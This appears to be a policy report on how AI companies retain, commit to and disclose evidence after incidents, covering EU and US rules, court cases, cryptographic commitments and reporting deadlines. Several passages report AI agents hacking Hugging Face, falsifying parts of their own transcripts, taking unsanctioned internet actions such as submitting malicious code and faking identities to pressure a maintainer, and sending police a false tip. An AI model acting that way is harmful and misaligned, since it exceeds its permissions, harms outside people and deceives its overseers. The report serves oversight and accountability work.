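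Article 73, on serious incidents involving high-risk systems, deals with overwritten evidence more directly. During its investigation, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, but it can make the change once it has told them.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) better suits the companies that build the most capable models. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to keep the information they gather when tracking and reporting serious incidents. They must keep it for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to developers whether or not they sign, and those that don't sign must show compliance another way.

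Five years is long enough for most reviews, but the promise covers only information that the developer has gathered. If a 30-day rule deletes the transcripts before anyone notices an incident, the developer will have no transcripts to keep. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but that the EU regime does not require an independent external investigation.

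### Three state laws that require reports

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents to the state. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) argues that these laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and largely bears this out. It sets deadlines for reports but no retention period for transcripts, prompts or logs. Its one retention rule applies to the safety documents developers must publish. A developer that removes trade secrets or other sensitive material from them must keep the unredacted information for five years. This would let an official compare the full safety plan with the public one, but it doesn't preserve evidence of what an agent did.

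New York lawmakers came closer to a rule on evidence. The bill they first passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. That would have preserved test methods and results, though not necessarily the raw logs of an incident. The legislature later rewrote the law to resemble California's, and LaRoche's criticism covers the rewritten version too.

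Illinois's governor signed the third law in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes it as substantially modelled on the other two. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of the largest developers, starting in 2028. Auditors will need records, so the audits may encourage better record-keeping, but auditors can't examine logs that a company deleted months before the audit.

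LaRoche's argument is therefore right about incident evidence, although the laws do address retention to some extent. GovAI reaches a similar view and recommends that policymakers specify which data developers must preserve. It also wants the reporting rules to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. This matters because, in California, a retention rule limited to reportable incidents would have missed the Hugging Face attack.

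A useful rule would probably require the company to keep transcripts with a time for each action, the instructions and model version, the command logs, the monitoring alerts and the related staff messages. It would also need to apply before an incident happens, because a duty that begins when the incident is reported can't protect anything the company deleted before it knew of the problem.

### Guidance from Washington

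Federal agencies have recently published two documents that are relevant to how long records are kept. Both call AI "super intelligence" because President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 telling agencies to use the term. Goudsward (2026) reported in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the Justice Department passed the instruction to its staff a week later.

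The first document is the set of ten incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. One of the ten is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. Adoption is voluntary, though the NSA (2026) says the agencies "strongly encourage" it. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on test environments for AI models. More detail may follow, since NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

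The second document could have more effect on what companies do. On 3 December, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a nine-page memo on how prosecutors should judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Prosecutors consider these programmes when deciding whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. According to Robinson, Blanche tells them to ask whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided, warned and did, and of what the system did.

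The memo says prosecutors should examine choices such as zero data retention, asking whether the choice was reasonable given the risks of the use and whether the company kept other evidence. It also suggests asking whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside firms, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began. A company that uses zero data retention for sensitive documents but keeps its own detailed log should be able to defend that choice, which would be harder for a company that let an agent sign contracts overnight and kept no records.

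Blanche created no new legal obligation and required no particular method of recordkeeping. The Department of Justice (2026) presented the guidance as a way to make its assessments predictable, and Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the department does not intend to act as a "general regulator" of AI. Companies may still treat the questions as a checklist, because few would want to meet a prosecutor without answers. But a reliable account from the company's own systems can satisfy a prosecutor, so the memo gives companies a reason to keep records but not necessarily to deposit hashes with outside parties.

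| Rule or guidance | What it covers | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems, for at least six months | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical and compliance documents, for ten years | Yes, from the same dates |
| EU Code of Practice | Information gathered about serious incidents, for at least five years | Developers choose whether to sign |
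| California's SB 53 | Unredacted safety documents, for five years | Yes, since January 2026 |
| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Evidence of incidents in training and testing | No |
| Justice Department memo | Whether records give a reliable account | No, but it guides prosecutors |

### Reasons to delete

Keeping every record forever would be a mistake, because transcripts and staff messages contain personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep such data no longer than their purpose needs. People can also ask a company to erase data about them, although it may refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim. The possibility of a future incident is a weak reason to keep a customer's medical questions for ten years, but a much stronger reason to keep an agent's commands from a hacking test for six months.

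Old records are also a security risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found working credentials, and transcripts of an attack like that can contain passwords, stolen code and instructions for breaking into particular systems, all of which would be useful to an intruder. A company should at least cancel any exposed credentials and keep the archive apart from the systems its agents can reach.

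The cost of keeping records depends on what the company stores. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a company that produced a terabyte of transcripts every day would pay about $3,700 a month to keep the latest six months of them, and about $37,000 a month to keep the latest five years. For tests the size of OpenAI's, keeping six months of hourly copies of the working environments would cost over $1 million a month.

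Another, less respectable reason for short retention periods is that a plaintiff can't use a message that no longer exists. Lawyers may therefore favour them even when storage is cheap and nobody's privacy is at stake.

CISA's logging guidance sensibly recommends tying every retention decision to a specific question that somebody would need to answer during an incident. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* adds the agency's warning that a log can be useless if it arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps. Under CISA's approach, an AI company might keep the text of its agents' runs for a year and copies of their working environments for a week, and automatically stop deleting both when there is any alert.

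### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A 2025 court order against OpenAI shows the problems that can arise when these questions are settled after a dispute has begun. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had told its users. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations, in which case the surviving ones would be a biased sample.

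On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. It covered the free version of ChatGPT, the Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, and developers who used the models through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI said the order did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or developers with zero data retention agreements, for whom there were no logs to preserve.

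OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, imposed a heavy engineering burden and rested on speculation about who deletes chats and why. Some users tried and failed to intervene on privacy grounds. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge.

On 9 October, Wang approved an agreement between the two sides that ended OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. It described the stored data as dating from April to September 2025. The April start fits the 30-day rule, since an order in mid-May could still preserve chats deleted in mid-April, but none deleted earlier.

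The publishers' concern about bias was fair, and so was OpenAI's concern about scale. For more than four months, the company stored deleted conversations from a very large number of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, because nobody had agreed beforehand on a smaller sample that would answer the question. An AI incident should usually be easier to handle, because investigators can often limit a hold to one test, a few models and the staff who worked on them, provided the company's records identify which runs belong to which test.

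### What happens when a company loses evidence

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence in federal civil cases. It applies only if a company lost information it should have preserved because it was in a lawsuit or expected one, failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and can't restore or replace it. The court then has two levels of response.

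- If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. It might let the other side present evidence about the missing messages, for example.
- If the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court may presume that the evidence was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against the company.

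Before 2015, some federal courts imposed the harsher sanctions for negligence alone. The current rule requires intent, partly because companies had been keeping huge amounts of data for fear of punishment over an honest mistake.

Suppose the staff chat deletes messages after 30 days, so the engineer's note of 3 July will disappear on 2 August. On 25 July the company learns that its agents have broken into another firm, and it should expect a lawsuit. If it forgets to switch off the deletion, a court can try to repair the harm, and if a manager deliberately leaves it on, the court can presume that the messages were unfavourable to the company. But if the chat deletes messages after 14 days, the note is gone by 17 July, before anyone knew of the break-in, and the company will probably face no sanction. The rule addresses holds that come too late but has much less effect on retention periods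 that are too short.

Courts can take a late hold seriously, as they did with Google. Many of its internal chats were deleted after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on, and Google still left that choice to employees after lawsuits over its app store had begun. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to keep them from its opponents. In one of those cases, which Epic Games brought and won, the court told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google.

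Outside reviewers of an AI incident can't ask a judge to penalize a company for failing to preserve records. When METR and Redwood found in August that most of the relevant transcripts were missing from their set, they could describe the gap and ask for more. An access agreement could give future reviewers something closer to Rule 37(e) by requiring the company to preserve records from the day it learns of an incident and allowing the reviewers to state publicly which records it deleted after that.

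## What can be checked when the records are confidential?

Outsiders who are not allowed to read a company's records can still check whether the records existed at a stated time, whether anyone has changed them since, and how many the company is withholding. These checks work only if the company lodged commitments early and made a separate one for each small enough piece of the records. Only someone with access can judge whether the withheld records would change the account of the incident, although new methods may eventually let software answer some questions of this kind.

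### Why companies withhold records, and from whom

Transcripts can reveal trade secrets about how a model reasons, personal data about users and staff, and security details such as passwords or working attack methods. Lawyers may also want to keep any analysis of the incident out of court. In the Hugging Face review, OpenAI treated even small details as trade secrets. According to METR, OpenAI removed figures on transcript length and half the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

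What people can check depends on how much the company shows them. The table assumes that it lodged commitments before the review.

| Audience | What they see | What they can verify | What they can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site reviewers | Full records, under a confidentiality agreement | Contents, dates, and whether published excerpts are typical | Whether they received everything, unless they also have a numbered log |
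| Regulators | Required reports, and any records the law lets them demand | Dates, and the reports as far as the records allow | Anything in an analysis that is privileged or that nobody wrote down |
| The public | Excerpts and summaries | Dates, wording and the number of records withheld | Whether the excerpts are typical |

If the public has a copy of the lodged hash, the company can't show one set of files to reviewers and a different set to a court. Reviewers can in turn confirm for the public that the withheld files are real.

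### Hashes that people can guess

A company can deposit the hash of a confidential file today and decide later who may see the file. Until then, the hash of a long transcript reveals nothing useful, but someone could work out the full contents of a short or predictable record from its hash.

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, illustrates this with Social Security numbers. There are only a billion possible numbers, so someone with a laptop can hash them all within minutes and then look up the number behind any hash. The FTC adds that email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses can be guessed in the same way.

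Many incident records are just as predictable. Suppose a monitoring alert always names one of 1,200 agents, one of 50 types of alert and the minute of the day. That allows 1,200 × 50 × 1,440 = 86.4 million possible alerts, and a computer that tries ten million hashes a second would test them all in under nine seconds. A staff note is harder to guess, but somebody who had heard a rumour about it could test likely wordings.

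The company can prevent this by adding a random value, which cryptographers call a salt, before it computes the hash:

$$c = H(s \,\|\, m)$$

Here $m$ is the record, $s$ is the salt, the two bars mean joining them, and $c$ is the commitment that the company lodges. With a salt of 128 random bits, even somebody who guessed the record exactly would have to try up to $2^{128}$ salts to confirm the guess, which is infeasible. When the company discloses the record, it also discloses the salt so that the reviewer can repeat the calculation.

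The IETF, which publishes internet standards, suggests salts of this size in its format for digital credentials and requires a different salt for each item. If a company used the same salt for every record, disclosing one record would make all the others guessable again. The salt also needs a fixed length or its own field. Otherwise, a company that had hashed "not safe to continue" could later claim that "not" was the end of the salt and that the record read "safe to continue".

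An engineer who kept a copy of the 3 July note could not match it to the lodged hash without the salt, which the company might have destroyed. The recorder should therefore send each author the salt for their own messages.

### Publishing 30 excerpts from 1,300 transcripts

Suppose OpenAI had divided each of the about 1,300 transcripts in the Hugging Face review into 1,000 entries, one for each action or passage of reasoning. Suppose also that on 14 July it had salted and hashed every entry, combined the hashes in a Merkle tree, and deposited the root along with the number of transcripts and entries. In August it would then publish 30 single-entry excerpts, the number it allowed METR to quote.

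With each excerpt, OpenAI would publish the salt and an inclusion proof. The proof needs 10 hashes to connect the entry to its transcript and 11 more to connect the transcript to the root, for a total of 672 bytes. With a 16-byte salt for each excerpt, the evidence for all 30 is about 21 kilobytes. A reader who repeats the calculation and reaches the lodged root knows that the excerpt belongs to the committed set and that nobody has edited it since 14 July.

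Readers can also calculate how many entries OpenAI withheld. It committed to 1.3 million entries and published 30, leaving 1,299,970 unpublished. At least 1,270 of the transcripts have no published entries.

The count is only useful if each hash corresponds to a real record. The IETF format allows decoys, which are random hashes that correspond to no record, to hide how many items a person has withheld from a credential. In an incident log, a company that had lost a transcript could claim that its hash was a decoy. The company and its reviewers should therefore agree not to use decoys.

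None of this shows that the choice of excerpts was fair. Suppose that agents hesitated before joining the attack in 40 of the 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could take all 30 excerpts from those 40, and every one would pass the check. Readers would conclude that hesitation was normal, although it occurred in only about 3% of the transcripts.

Choosing the transcripts at random would solve this problem. For example, 30 transcripts could be selected using a number that a public randomness beacon publishes after the root is lodged. If no agent hesitated in those 30, readers could be 95% confident that hesitation occurred in fewer than about one transcript in ten. But a random transcript may contain a password or a trade secret, so a company would rarely agree to publish it. On-site reviewers could instead read the random sample and say whether the published excerpts resemble it.

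The size of the committed pieces determines what the company can redact. If OpenAI had hashed each transcript whole, readers would need an entire transcript to check one sentence. Even if it had hashed each entry separately, replacing half an agent's name would change the entry's hash, and the excerpt would fail the check. Committing to every word separately would allow such a cut, but it would also allow the company to black out "not" in "I should not use these credentials". Readers would see that a word was missing but not know which one. The hash and salt for each word would also take up 48 bytes, several times the length of most words. A sensible compromise is one piece for each action or passage, with separate pieces for names, passwords and sensitive figures.

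Readers cannot use a commitment to check whether a paraphrase is accurate, so they have to rely on the reviewers who saw the original. METR put paraphrased reasoning in curly brackets to distinguish it from quotation.

Checkable redaction is ready to use. *On Cryptographic Mechanisms for the Selective Disclosure of Verifiable Credentials* (2024) describes a Merkle tree for digital credentials, with one salt per item. Petra, a system presented in *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange* (2025), does something similar for inventories of software components. Petra builds one tree before redaction and another afterwards, so a customer can detect tampering with either version.

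### Sealed deposits

A hash is of little use if the company deletes the file. To guard against this, the company could deposit an encrypted copy with a regulator or an escrow agent, a neutral firm that holds something until agreed conditions are met. It could split the decryption key into three shares, one each for itself, the agent and the regulator, so that any two can open the deposit. The regulator would then need one other party's agreement to read the records, but the company could not block access just by withholding its own share.

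An escrow agent can't tell encrypted transcripts from encrypted gibberish, so when the company makes the deposit, a reviewer should open a few randomly chosen files and check them against the lodged root.

The technology is ordinary. Software customers have long used escrow agents to hold source code in case a supplier goes out of business. Agreeing on who may open the deposit, and when, would probably be harder than building it.

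### Asking questions of records nobody may read

Secure hardware could let outsiders ask about records without reading them. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs a program out of reach of the machine's owner and signs a statement identifying the program. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, put an AI auditor in such an environment and let it inspect a private set of files. An outsider sends the auditor questions and can receive only true, false, unsure or error in reply.

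With four possible answers, each question can leak at most two bits of information. A limit of 40 questions therefore caps the leak at

$$40 \times \log_2 4 = 80 \text{ bits}$$

which is about ten characters of plain text. Rowstron tested the prototype on the code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private and asking about five properties, such as whether it implemented the system in the paper. It correctly told the right code from code that Rowstron had deliberately mismatched.

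A regulator could use a system like this to ask whether any staff message before 11 July mentioned agents looking for login details. Rowstron's auditor starts by checking a list of file hashes, but the company makes that list when the audit begins and could have removed a message the day before. Comparing the list with commitments from July would reveal the removal.

Other weaknesses are harder to fix. The company could hide instructions to the AI auditor in its own files. Rowstron's log would preserve the evidence, but the company keeps the log private unless compelled to open it. The auditor must also use either a small model inside the protected environment or a stronger one run by an outside provider, which would then see some of the data. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. This arrangement may be acceptable for a few narrow questions, but reviewers would learn much less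 from a one-word answer than from reading the messages.

Secure hardware can also help when the model is confidential. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes earlier work in which auditors run safety tests on this hardware, so outsiders can confirm which model was tested and that nobody altered the results. Incident reviewers could rerun an agent's original instructions this way if the company still had the model.

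Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data or requiring anyone to trust a chip. For example, the company could prove that a particular model produced a particular passage of reasoning, which would expose an edit to a few lines of a transcript.

These proofs are quick to check but slow to make. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), lists one system that needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a transcript of a million tokens would take about four and a half days on one processor. A newer system from Attestable handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, which would cut this to a little over five hours. Proofs for 1,300 such transcripts would then take 100 processors about three days, if very long transcripts take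 no more time per token. A company could do that after a serious incident, but hardly for everything its agents do.

Another obstacle, besides speed, is that the systems Xia and colleagues measured first convert the model to a simpler number format, which can change the model's output. A company might therefore have to run its agents in that format from the start. Proofs about how a company trained its model are at an earlier stage, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes recent work as beginning to produce prototypes. One of its examples proves that a company trained a decision tree, a much simpler kind of model, under fairness constraints.

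Some questions also depend on facts or judgments from outside the calculation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa and Guan, 2026) shows that, in a standard idealised model of cryptography, zero-knowledge proofs cannot cover all computations that rely on human judgment, a physical experiment or the web, but they can if the outside source signs each answer. A proof about an agent's web requests might therefore need signed replies from the websites. Judging whether 30 excerpts are a fair selection would still require a person to read the transcripts and sign a verdict.

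### When lawyers run the investigation

US law gives companies two main ways to keep an investigation confidential. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, and work-product protection covers material prepared because of expected litigation. If a company's lawyers hire the technical investigators, the company can argue that the investigators' report is protected.

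Capital One tried this after an intruder obtained data on about 106 million people in the US and Canada. The bank discovered the breach on 19 July 2019 and hired outside lawyers the next day. On 24 July the lawyers engaged Mandiant, a security firm already under contract with the bank to investigate such incidents. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) explains why the plan failed. The new agreement covered the same services as the old contract, and the bank first paid for them from a budget for "business critical" expenses. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers, but it later reached the board, regulators, the auditor and about 50 employees outside the legal department.

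In May 2020 a magistrate judge ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers suing it, and a district judge upheld the order in June. The bank would have wanted a report anyway, and it had not shown that Mandiant would have written a substantially different one if nobody had expected a lawsuit. *Palmer v. Hoffman* also depended on whether a document was prepared for litigation. The railroad in that case could not use its engineer's statement because it had taken the statement with litigation in mind.

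The Capital One ruling appears to have made some companies write less. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 people who work on security breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases had produced a written report before the ruling, and that at least 75% now produced none. Another said that when plaintiffs ask for a report, "it's much easier to just say 'I'm sorry, we don't have one.'" A regulator had mostly stopped asking for reports. Investigators who did write them sometimes had to negotiate the wording, and one described a long argument over the phrase "the server was vulnerable". These are individual accounts, but most of the lawyers in the study discouraged formal reports. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* quotes published legal advice to the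 same effect.

Courts don't all agree with the Capital One ruling. In 2025 the Sixth Circuit blocked an order requiring the energy company FirstEnergy to hand over files from its internal investigations of a bribery scheme, according to NYU's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege and Work-Product Protections in Internal Investigations* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations* adds that FirstEnergy did not lose this protection by giving its conclusions to the government. But Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* finds that some courts remain sceptical about protecting reports on data breaches. A company can't be sure which approach a court will take, so its lawyers have reason to be cautious about what anyone writes down.

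Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) point out in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that privilege does not cover the underlying facts. Transcripts, server logs and most staff messages exist whether or not a lawyer is involved, so a court can usually order a company to produce them. Commitments would show whether these records had changed. Outsiders would then have to repeat the analysis themselves, which was a large job at OpenAI even with the company's help.

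Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting investigators' reports whether or not lawyers are involved, while requiring companies to disclose specified evidence and analysis. This is a good idea for AI incidents too. Investigators could write frankly about what went wrong, and a company that had already committed to its logs could not revise them before disclosing them.

### What reviewers gain from confidentiality

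Companies would probably show reviewers less if they expected everything they showed to become public. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but recipients may use it only for listed safety and security purposes.

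AI companies have an obvious interest in this argument, but the response to the Capital One ruling supports it. The ruling made one kind of report easier for opponents to obtain, and many lawyers then advised their clients to stop producing it. OpenAI could have refused to admit outside reviewers, so a demand for full publication might have left the public with only the company's own report.

A salted root reveals nothing about the records behind it, so confidentiality doesn't justify refusing to lodge one. The number of records may occasionally be sensitive, as the length of the transcripts apparently was for OpenAI. In that case, a company could also lodge a salted hash of the number and show the number itself only to the on-site reviewers.

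## How do reporting and review timetables change what can be verified?

A company can revise its account of an incident until someone else holds a record that would contradict it. How much reviewers can verify therefore depends heavily on how soon after the event a record exists outside the company's control. In the incidents that AI organisations disclosed in 2026, outsiders waited from ten days to more than seven months to learn what had happened.

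The gap has two parts:

$$\text{gap} = (t_{\text{discovery}} - t_{\text{event}}) + (t_{\text{outside record}} - t_{\text{discovery}})$$

Reporting deadlines run from when the company discovers the incident, so they limit only the delay after discovery. Better monitoring shortens the delay before it. If a company lodges a hash of its logs every night, each log entry is covered by a lodged hash within a day, even if nobody notices the incident for months.

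A long gap gives people a chance to change a record, but it doesn't show that anyone did. The best evidence on how often people change records comes from executive pay.

### Backdated stock options

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Companies usually set this price at the market price on the day they grant the option, so the executive gains if the official grant date is a day when the share price was low. Suppose a share falls from $50 to $40 on 12 March and returns to $50 by 30 March. A board that approves the grant on 30 March but dates it 12 March has given the executive the right to buy a $50 share for $40.

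Until 2002, US executives could often wait until 45 days after the company's financial year ended to report a stock option grant. From 29 August 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, required a report within two business days and published it a day later. Heron and Lie (2006) used this change as a natural experiment in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*

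The study examined share prices around grants to chief executives, leaving out grants that fell on the anniversary of an earlier one, because a company can't easily backdate a grant it has scheduled. For each share, it calculated the abnormal return, the difference between the actual return and the return a standard model predicted from the wider market. If companies were looking back and choosing grant dates when the price had been low, shares would tend to do unusually badly before the official grant date and unusually well after it.

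Under the old rule, the average abnormal return across 1,647 grants at large companies between January 2000 and August 2002 was −5.6% over the 30 trading days up to the grant and +3.7% over the next 30. For 1,578 grants at large companies after the rule changed, the figures were −1.0% and +1.0%. Heron and Lie concluded that about 80% of the pattern had disappeared.

They then divided all the later grants, including those at smaller companies, by how quickly the executive reported them.

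| Reported to the SEC | Grants | Abnormal return, 30 days up to the grant | Abnormal return, 30 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one trading day | 670 | −0.35% | +0.27% |
| After two trading days | 1,857 | −1.18% | +1.85% |
| After three trading days | 546 | −1.81% | +2.57% |
| Later | 663 | −3.14% | +7.31% |

Neither figure in the first row differs statistically from zero. About a fifth of the executives missed the two-day deadline, and the pattern was strongest among the latest reports.

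Investors were also watching executives more closely after the collapses of Enron and WorldCom, which could explain some of the improvement. Heron and Lie reply that closer scrutiny would not explain why the pattern survived among late reports and vanished among early ones. This is reasonable, but backdating can itself make a report late, as when a board decides on 30 March to date a grant 12 March. So the table is good evidence of where backdating was still happening, but it doesn't show that slow paperwork leads people to backdate.

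The comparison before and after August 2002 is better evidence that the deadline worked, at least for large companies. Smaller companies' shares still rose an abnormal 3.9% in the 30 days after a grant under the new rule, and the study has no earlier figures for these companies. Heron and Lie suggest that smaller companies' more volatile share prices make backdating more rewarding.

### How far the comparison carries over

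In both settings, an organisation controls a date, may benefit from changing it and reports it to outsiders later. Most of the suspicious pattern disappeared after the SEC's rule, even though the rule involved no cryptography and many executives broke it. This is good reason to expect that recording evidence early with an outside party would discourage backdating in AI incidents too.

However, the 80% figure doesn't apply to AI incidents. Backdating an option directly enriched the executive, while the benefit of redating a staff message is less certain. Heron and Lie could also detect backdating across thousands of grants because share prices gave them an outside benchmark. Reviewers of AI incidents have far fewer cases and no market price that would help them detect a backdated note.

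The SEC's deadline ran from the grant itself, so a company that dated a grant 12 March and reported it on 30 March had visibly broken the rule. An AI company's deadline runs from when it discovers the incident, and often only its own alerts and messages show when that was. If a company discovered an incident on 1 July and reported it on 30 July, it could appear to meet a 15-day deadline by giving 16 July as the date of discovery. Nothing suggests that any company did this in 2026, but a regulator would struggle to detect it without an independently dated copy of the first alert.

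### The legal deadlines

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider becomes aware of the incident |
| EU Code of Practice | 15 days, or 10 for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
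| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe that it happened |

Article 73 will probably have little effect before the EU's main rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 defines a reportable incident exactly as the California and New York laws do.

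No federal law sets a deadline specifically for AI incidents. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

The California report is short. It must give the incident's nature and date, and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Developers send it confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The public can't obtain it through a records request (CalMatters, 2025), but the governor and legislators may see it, possibly with trade secrets removed. In 2027, the office will begin publishing its own report on the incidents it hears about.

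A confidential report still helps with verification, because the state holds a dated copy that the company can't change. If the company later gave a different date for the incident, officials would notice. But a few sentences of description contain very little information about the underlying files, so a company could edit every transcript after sending the report without contradicting it.

### Why California did not count the Hugging Face attack

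At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told the news site Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. As nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited, only the fourth kind could apply. It has several conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

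- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
- The way it happened shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less sure, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. They think the catastrophic-risk condition would be the hardest to meet. They are probably right that the law is unclear here, but Snow's answer is a plausible reading.

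The timing of that answer is a bigger concern. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's finding that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts came out on 26 August, 16 days after the hearing. The finding might not have changed the state's view, because the condition about catastrophic risk would still have applied. But under the law, a company must decide whether its model was deceptive before it has to report anything, and the investigation that could answer this may take weeks. Arnold and Llerena wrote that reporting is supposed to produce that information.

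OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI. The most likely reason for the difference is that the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody is injured. If the five-day reporting period started on 20 July, when OpenAI staff connected their alert to the attack, a first report was due by 25 July.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that even the European rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and a company can always report more than it has to.

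### How long outsiders waited in 2026

| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation found it | Outsiders told by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Agents in a UK government test target real people | From 25 July | 28 July | 4 August | Up to 10 days |
| Anthropic's models enter outside systems, first three cases | From April | From 23 July | 30 July | At least three months for the earliest |
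| Anthropic's models enter outside systems, fourth case | January | August | 9 September | Over seven months |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 81 days |

The second case involved the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which usually examines other organisations' models but here held the records of its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

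AISI's monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The response was fast, but the first unsanctioned action was already up to three days old. AISI concedes that real-time monitoring of the test could have caught the behaviour sooner.

Anthropic took much longer to discover its incidents. It began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and a week later it reported three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and it contained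 a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude looked more closely at 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Preparing for an outside review exposed the January incident, which the company's own search had missed. If METR had asked for transcripts a few months later, outsiders might also have learned of it later.

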